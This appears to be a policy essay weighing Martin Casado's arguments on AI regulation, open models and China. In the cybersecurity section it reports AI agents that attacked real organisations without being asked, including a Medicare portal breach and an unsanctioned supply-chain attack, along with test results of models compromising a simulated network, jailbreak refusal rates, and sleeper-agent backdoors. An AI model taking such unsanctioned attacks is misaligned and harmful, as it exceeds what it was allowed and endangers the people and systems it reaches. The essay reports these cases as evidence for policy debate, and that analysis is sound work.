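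Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. The comparison is a reason to look hard at who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that delay is wrong. They also found that five of the 17 authors on Song's proposal had industry ties that it did not disclose. Song was not among the five, but Fei-Fei Li was, as a co-founder of World Labs. Casado sits on the World Labs board, and his essay called the group "a highly respected collection of organized experts" without mentioning the connection.

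Their argument is weakest on how much process rules would burden companies. They say a process rule with a badly chosen threshold would at worst give some companies extra paperwork, a risk they call "practically negligible". But one of their 15 goals would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers, so a reporting duty could also affect lawsuits. Casado had warned Ramamurthy and Krishnan about much the same mechanism in August 2024, when he said that judges would hold poorer companies to Anthropic's standard. The case for process rules is strongest where they only require disclosure, and Casado doesn't answer that version in his essay.

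### Whether the condition has been met

At Disrupt, Casado asked how AI differs from using Google. Cybersecurity now provides a clear answer, because in 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a network by themselves, while a search engine can only help someone learn how to do so.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI had built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last attempt, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes'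 *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026).

Those failures also mean Casado was right that nobody had shown such a risk in 2024. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this, the far weaker models available then could not have done it either.

The test has important limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test also compared models with one another, so it did not measure how much they add to what skilled human hackers can do with ordinary tools. A good team might also have broken into the network. The attack is new because it needs so little money and no expert to carry it out.

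Tests on real software and hardware are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on "hard" tasks than on "medium" ones, so the labels are only a rough guide. Still, the newer model scored at least about twice as high as the older one at every level except the highest, where neither solved any tasks.

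Safeguards reduce the risk further. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can still try many times.

Refusals may not offer protection for long once open models catch up, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to train it not to refuse. In mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps in closed models' skills.

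So there is an added risk in the usual sense of the term, though nobody can yet say how much damage it will cause. Casado could reply that hacking is an old kind of harm that is already illegal, and that the right response is better defence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that way, telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

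But OpenAI has now specified the risk in a written threshold for "Critical" cyber capability. A model meets the threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has since put both Astra models at that level, and the institute said its results supported the rating.

#### Agents that nobody told to attack

Incidents with AI agents fit even Casado's narrower definition fairly well. In January 2026 he said he might consider rules on development if someone built a thing "you couldn't contain" and showed that it posed a risk that today's computer systems don't. He added, "We have not shown that at all."

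By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month. In June one of the agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

During what it described as a routine cyber evaluation, Britain's AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents' model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through the software or suppliers it relies on. In simulations, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

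Programs have escaped their makers' control before. The Morris worm did far more damage than its author intended, but it followed instructions that a person had written. These agents chose an attack that nobody had asked for. That also makes existing law hard to apply, because the main American statute against hacking punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. Two organisations with every reason to contain such systems failed to. This doesn't show that containment is impossible, but it is enough to start the discussion Casado said he would be willing to have.

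Given this evidence, Casado can no longer base his case in cybersecurity on the absence of a known risk, and has to argue about which rules would help. The evidence doesn't show that SB 1047 had the right remedy, because a lawmaker could accept all of it and still prefer stronger network defences or a simple reporting duty over liability for developers.

Much of this evidence also depends on the companies choosing to cooperate. The institute could test the Astra models without safeguards only because OpenAI cooperated, and AISI has described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary. If a developer stopped cooperating, the risk from its next model would go unmeasured, and under Casado's condition lawmakers would have no grounds to act.

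## Regulating use rather than development, and the effect on open models

Casado wants lawmakers to regulate how people use AI rather than how it is developed, at least until researchers establish what risk AI adds. He made this case most fully in January 2026, on an a16z podcast with Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault. Perault, who asked most of the questions, said lawmakers find rules on development "really appealing" and asked why AI should be treated differently from cars and airlines.

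### The case for regulating use

Casado's main argument was that a rule on development has to describe the system it covers, but there is "no single definition for AI" and older definitions now look silly. Developers can therefore escape the rule by building something slightly different. This argument is almost certainly Casado's, because Metacast's transcript attributes it to the same speaker as his other remarks, although its list of quotations credits Ramaswamy. Ramaswamy similarly argued that a law written for language models would be irrelevant within about a generation of models.

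Laws on use also need definitions, which can go out of date. A law on deepfakes or automated hiring, for example, has to say which systems it covers. SB 1047 depended little on its definition of AI, because its main duties applied only above a set amount of computing power and cost. Ramaswamy had a better solution, which was for lawmakers to find the gaps in existing law and fill them with technology-neutral rules that forbid fraud or discrimination whatever tool someone uses.

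He also compared AI to malware. Writing malware is not in itself a crime, he said, but sending it out to compromise computers is. The law draws this distinction because security teams use much of the same code to test their own defences. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, used the example of a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with one, he wrote, but has no separate regime for how companies make hammers.

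The hammer analogy works well for misuse but less well for defects, because a customer can sue the manufacturer if the head flies off in normal use. An AI agent that attacks a computer system without being told to is more like the defective hammer.

Perault's most practical point was that prosecutors may need technical training to build cases involving AI, and that agencies may need to share information. A law against AI fraud protects few people if investigators can't work out who committed it.

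Casado's one exception remains a method of development that someone has shown to be dangerous.

### Labenz's hard cases

Nathan Labenz had tested the distinction in June 2024 with two examples. The first came from his work on the GPT-4 red team, which looked for harmful behaviour before OpenAI released the model. He had told the model to act as a spear phisher, a fraudster who targets a particular person, and to get someone's mother's maiden name, and it played the part convincingly. Released versions also complied for several updates before OpenAI got them to refuse.

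Labenz asked Casado whether Meta should bear any legal responsibility if it released an open model without such refusals and a criminal used it to hurt someone. Casado said developers of general systems should not, unless they had "purposely trained" them for malicious behaviour. He cited Nmap, which scans networks, and Metasploit, which can exploit the weaknesses it finds. He said people once argued about whether to blame the makers of such tools, but decided to pursue the criminals because defenders also needed the tools. He called his own rule stricter, since he would hold someone responsible for building a model for crime.

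The comparison with security tools is fair, but Labenz was asking about carelessness, and Casado's rule covers only intent. Under that rule, Meta could know that its model ran phishing conversations and know of a cheap fix, yet skip the fix and owe the victims nothing. Negligence law would require Meta to take reasonable care. The victims might still lose, because users can train refusals out of an open model, which would make it hard to prove that Meta's omission caused the harm.

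Labenz's second case was a calling agent. A customer enters a phone number and a goal, and the software holds the whole conversation by voice. Labenz asked whether the company that sells the service is also responsible if a customer tells the software to scam or threaten someone.

Casado replied, "Why not the telephone company?" and added that Americans don't even hold gun makers liable. Labenz said the United States was an outlier in that respect. Guns are also a poor precedent for Casado because gun makers' protection comes largely from a special law that Congress passed in 2005, after cities and victims had begun suing them.

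Labenz then said that anyone selling an autonomous service should make sure it refuses egregiously criminal requests. "I think that's totally fair," Casado said. But he then described a much narrower duty, which would apply only to companies that had done nearly all the work of a crime and whose product had crime as "the primary use case". A company whose agents mostly book appointments would not have this duty, even if the agents also threatened people on request.

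His first answer is the better one. A company that runs a calling service can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers, so it could fairly easily meet a duty to refuse obvious crimes. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it depends more on who controls the system than on whether the rule covers use or development.

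Perault raised the same difficulty in 2026, asking how the distinction applies to OpenAI, which builds models and also runs ChatGPT. Casado didn't say which of OpenAI's activities were development and which were use. He turned to his exception for dangerous methods, and when Perault suggested "Fraud GPT" as an example, Casado replied that "even that would be use". He was right if he meant an application sold to fraudsters, but if he meant a model trained for fraud, his idea of use includes the developer's purpose in building it, and his distinction is really between good and bad intentions.

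#### Compute and voluntary policies

In the same 2024 interview, Labenz asked what level of investment, standards and testing good AI companies should commit to even if no law required it. Casado first objected to compute thresholds, saying there was "no correlation between danger and compute".

He made much the same claim about model size to Krishnan two months later. The claim is too strong, because more computing power has generally produced more capable models, which can do more harmful things.

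His colleagues later made a more careful objection in a16z's discussion of what counts as an AI startup, warning that a company could avoid a training-cost threshold by outsourcing some of the cost. Perault preferred thresholds based on a company's impact and market presence.

On voluntary policies, Casado said software companies had long identified things their products should not do and built systems to prevent them. He said social networks, for instance, should protect people from certain kinds of content. Some of these protections came from regulation, which he supported, and others from companies policing themselves. He wanted both to continue. He didn't say what an AI developer should test before release. Labenz was unsure about open releases in general, but thought it reasonable to demand some testing first.

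### Open models and China

Casado's argument against regulating development increasingly focused on China. On 15 August 2025, he and Anjney Midha discussed the change in American policy with their colleague Erik Torenberg. A month earlier, the White House had published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open models. Sriram Krishnan, who had questioned Casado about SB 1047 a year before, was by then advising the White House on AI.

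According to getAbstract's summary, Casado and Midha said that academics, startups and technologists had done little to oppose earlier restrictions, and that some in the industry had supported them. They criticised comparisons between open models and nuclear weapons. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, for example, likened releasing big models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain (Ramaswamy and Perault, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, 2026). Casado and Midha also thought policymakers had wrongly believed that America was far ahead of China. In the opening lines of the video, a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), a speaker says that abandoning a 40-year-old approach would need "a pretty damn good reason".

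They praised the Action Plan for involving technologists and for supporting better ways to evaluate AI, but thought it neglected universities. They also described open models as a business strategy. Governments and regulated industries want models they can control, and a company can release smaller models to attract users while selling access to its larger ones.

In January 2026 Casado blamed regulatory uncertainty for China's lead in open models. He said American companies had the best models but released few strong open ones because they feared new rules and copyright lawsuits, so hobbyists, academics and startups used Chinese models. He thought this was dangerous because open software often shapes later technology, as the Linux operating system did.

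As an example of the danger, he said a Chinese company could keep its largest model to itself for six months before releasing it, which would give the company a head start over American startups that depended on its models. In August, he and Midha had described much the same strategy as good business. The delay matters more when the company is in a rival country, but startups keep the weights they have already downloaded, and they can pay for an American closed model.

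Casado deliberately left out hidden backdoors. Labenz had raised that risk in 2024, citing Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models secretly trained to misbehave in certain conditions. There are also ordinary security problems, such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz cites a finding by NIST, the US standards agency, that Chinese models were 12 times more susceptible to it.

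Casado also discussed China's lead in open models in July 2025 on 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025) and that December on an a16z podcast (a16z, 2025). His Latent Space conversation is mainly about investing.

#### The 80 percent figure

In his best-known statistic, Casado estimated that 80 percent of the startups that pitch to a16z and use an open model use a Chinese one. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports that he gave the figure to The Economist and later clarified that only 20 to 30 percent of the startups pitching used open models, so 16 to 24 percent of all of them used Chinese open models.

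Others have since applied the figure too broadly. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* applies it to nearly all new AI startups, which overstates it at least threefold. Ramaswamy and Perault apply it to developers who build with open tools, a far larger group than the founders who pitch to one investor.

One example of the trend is Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools in which Casado led a16z's investment. On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Within a day a developer found signs in its network traffic that it came from Kimi K2.5, an open model by China's Moonshot. According to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, Cursor had trained the Chinese model further for coding. Tunguz thought the choice was simply practical, since the best open model available was Chinese.

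### Whether regulation is to blame

Ramaswamy asked Casado to answer a sceptic who thought China was "just better at this stuff". Casado conceded that it would be wrong to say "it's just regulation", but said it was "very, very clear" that uncertainty was keeping American companies from releasing strong open models.

Casado offered little evidence. He had noticed that American open models often seemed to be trained on synthetic data, which other models generate, and he guessed that companies used it to avoid copyright suits. That may be true, but copyright is existing law, which he says should apply to AI. Dropping every AI bill would not remove the risk of those suits.

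He also said that a venture capitalist had recently withdrawn an offer to a startup because of regulatory uncertainty, and that this would probably kill the company. He said job candidates asked about regulation "all of the time". These stories are some evidence that uncertainty hurts startups, but little evidence of why Meta or Google would withhold a model. A clear law could also reduce uncertainty, perhaps more reliably than another year of proposals would.

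The timing is also a problem for his argument. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model, in July 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature. The federal government never restricted open models. A Commerce Department agency recommended monitoring them without limiting their release, also in July 2024, and a year later the White House was actively encouraging them. Yet Casado was still describing a chill in January 2026. Companies plan models long in advance, so earlier fears could have had a delayed effect, but the delay alone isn't enough to explain a chill after so much good news for open models.

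Casado himself gave a simpler explanation. He called it a "classic case" in technology for the leader to keep its product proprietary, which lets it move faster, while the company in second place releases an open version. On that account, American companies would have a reason to keep their best models closed even if nobody had proposed any AI laws.

China also had its own reasons to favour open models, which didn't depend on US state or federal policy. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, wrote that open models let Beijing spread the cost of catching up, draw on foreign talent and expand abroad. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a US congressional commission, adds that sharing helps Chinese labs stay near the frontier with limited computing power. It also predicts that widespread use in factories and robots will produce data that American companies can't easily match.

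Price explains much of the demand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that, by Uber's figures, an AI code review costs $0.30 with the most expensive open model and between $0.50 and $2.50 with closed frontier models. By July 2026 companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But price doesn't explain why the cheap model is so often Chinese, which depends partly on American companies' decisions.

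Those decisions have begun to change. Tunguz writes that Nvidia has committed $26 billion over five years to open AI. According to an assessment on PodRocket, Google's Gemma 4 models match or beat Chinese Qwen models of the same size, and American open models are reaching adoption levels not seen since Llama 3. Krishnan, on his site sriramk, also sees several well-funded American teams at work. Friendlier policy may have helped, as Ramaswamy and Perault expected, but Nvidia also has a commercial motive, because people need chips to run open models.

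Regulatory uncertainty probably discouraged some releases. Ramaswamy and Perault say only that scepticism among policymakers "likely slowed" American open models, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Another a16z page, *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), says that regulatory fear "killed American open-source development", but the recent American releases contradict this. To separate regulation from other causes, researchers would need to know why particular companies held back particular models, and Casado has not given an American example.

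### Lobbying and the laws that passed

a16z's critics doubt that the firm wants strict rules on use either. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of its investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. One was Doublespeed, which received $1 million from an a16z programme in 2025. It runs thousands of fake social media accounts from real phones so that AI-generated advertisements seem to come from ordinary people. Its founder said that some of the supplement marketing he had worked on should probably be illegal.

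Johnston chose the firm's "most notorious" investments, so they don't show what its portfolio is usually like. They also don't refute Casado's argument, because fake accounts are a use of AI and his principle would allow lawmakers to ban them. The firm's political spending is more telling evidence. Johnston reports that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a fund for influencing elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. President Trump signed that order in December 2025. It singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, which largely regulates use.

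States have regulated developers anyway. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener, and most of it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is close to the market-based test Perault prefers. It leaves out developer liability for catastrophes, the part of SB 1047 that Casado disliked most. In December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

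Ramaswamy and Perault have argued on a16z's policy podcast that states may exceed their constitutional authority when they set rules for how companies build models, because Congress governs the national market. The courts may disagree, since in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though most of those farms are outside California.

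Casado's claim about open models can also be checked by seeing whether a large American company is willing to publish the weights of a model above SB 53's compute threshold. Google has kept releasing Gemma models since the law took effect, but they are a weaker test because they are small and probably fall far below the threshold.
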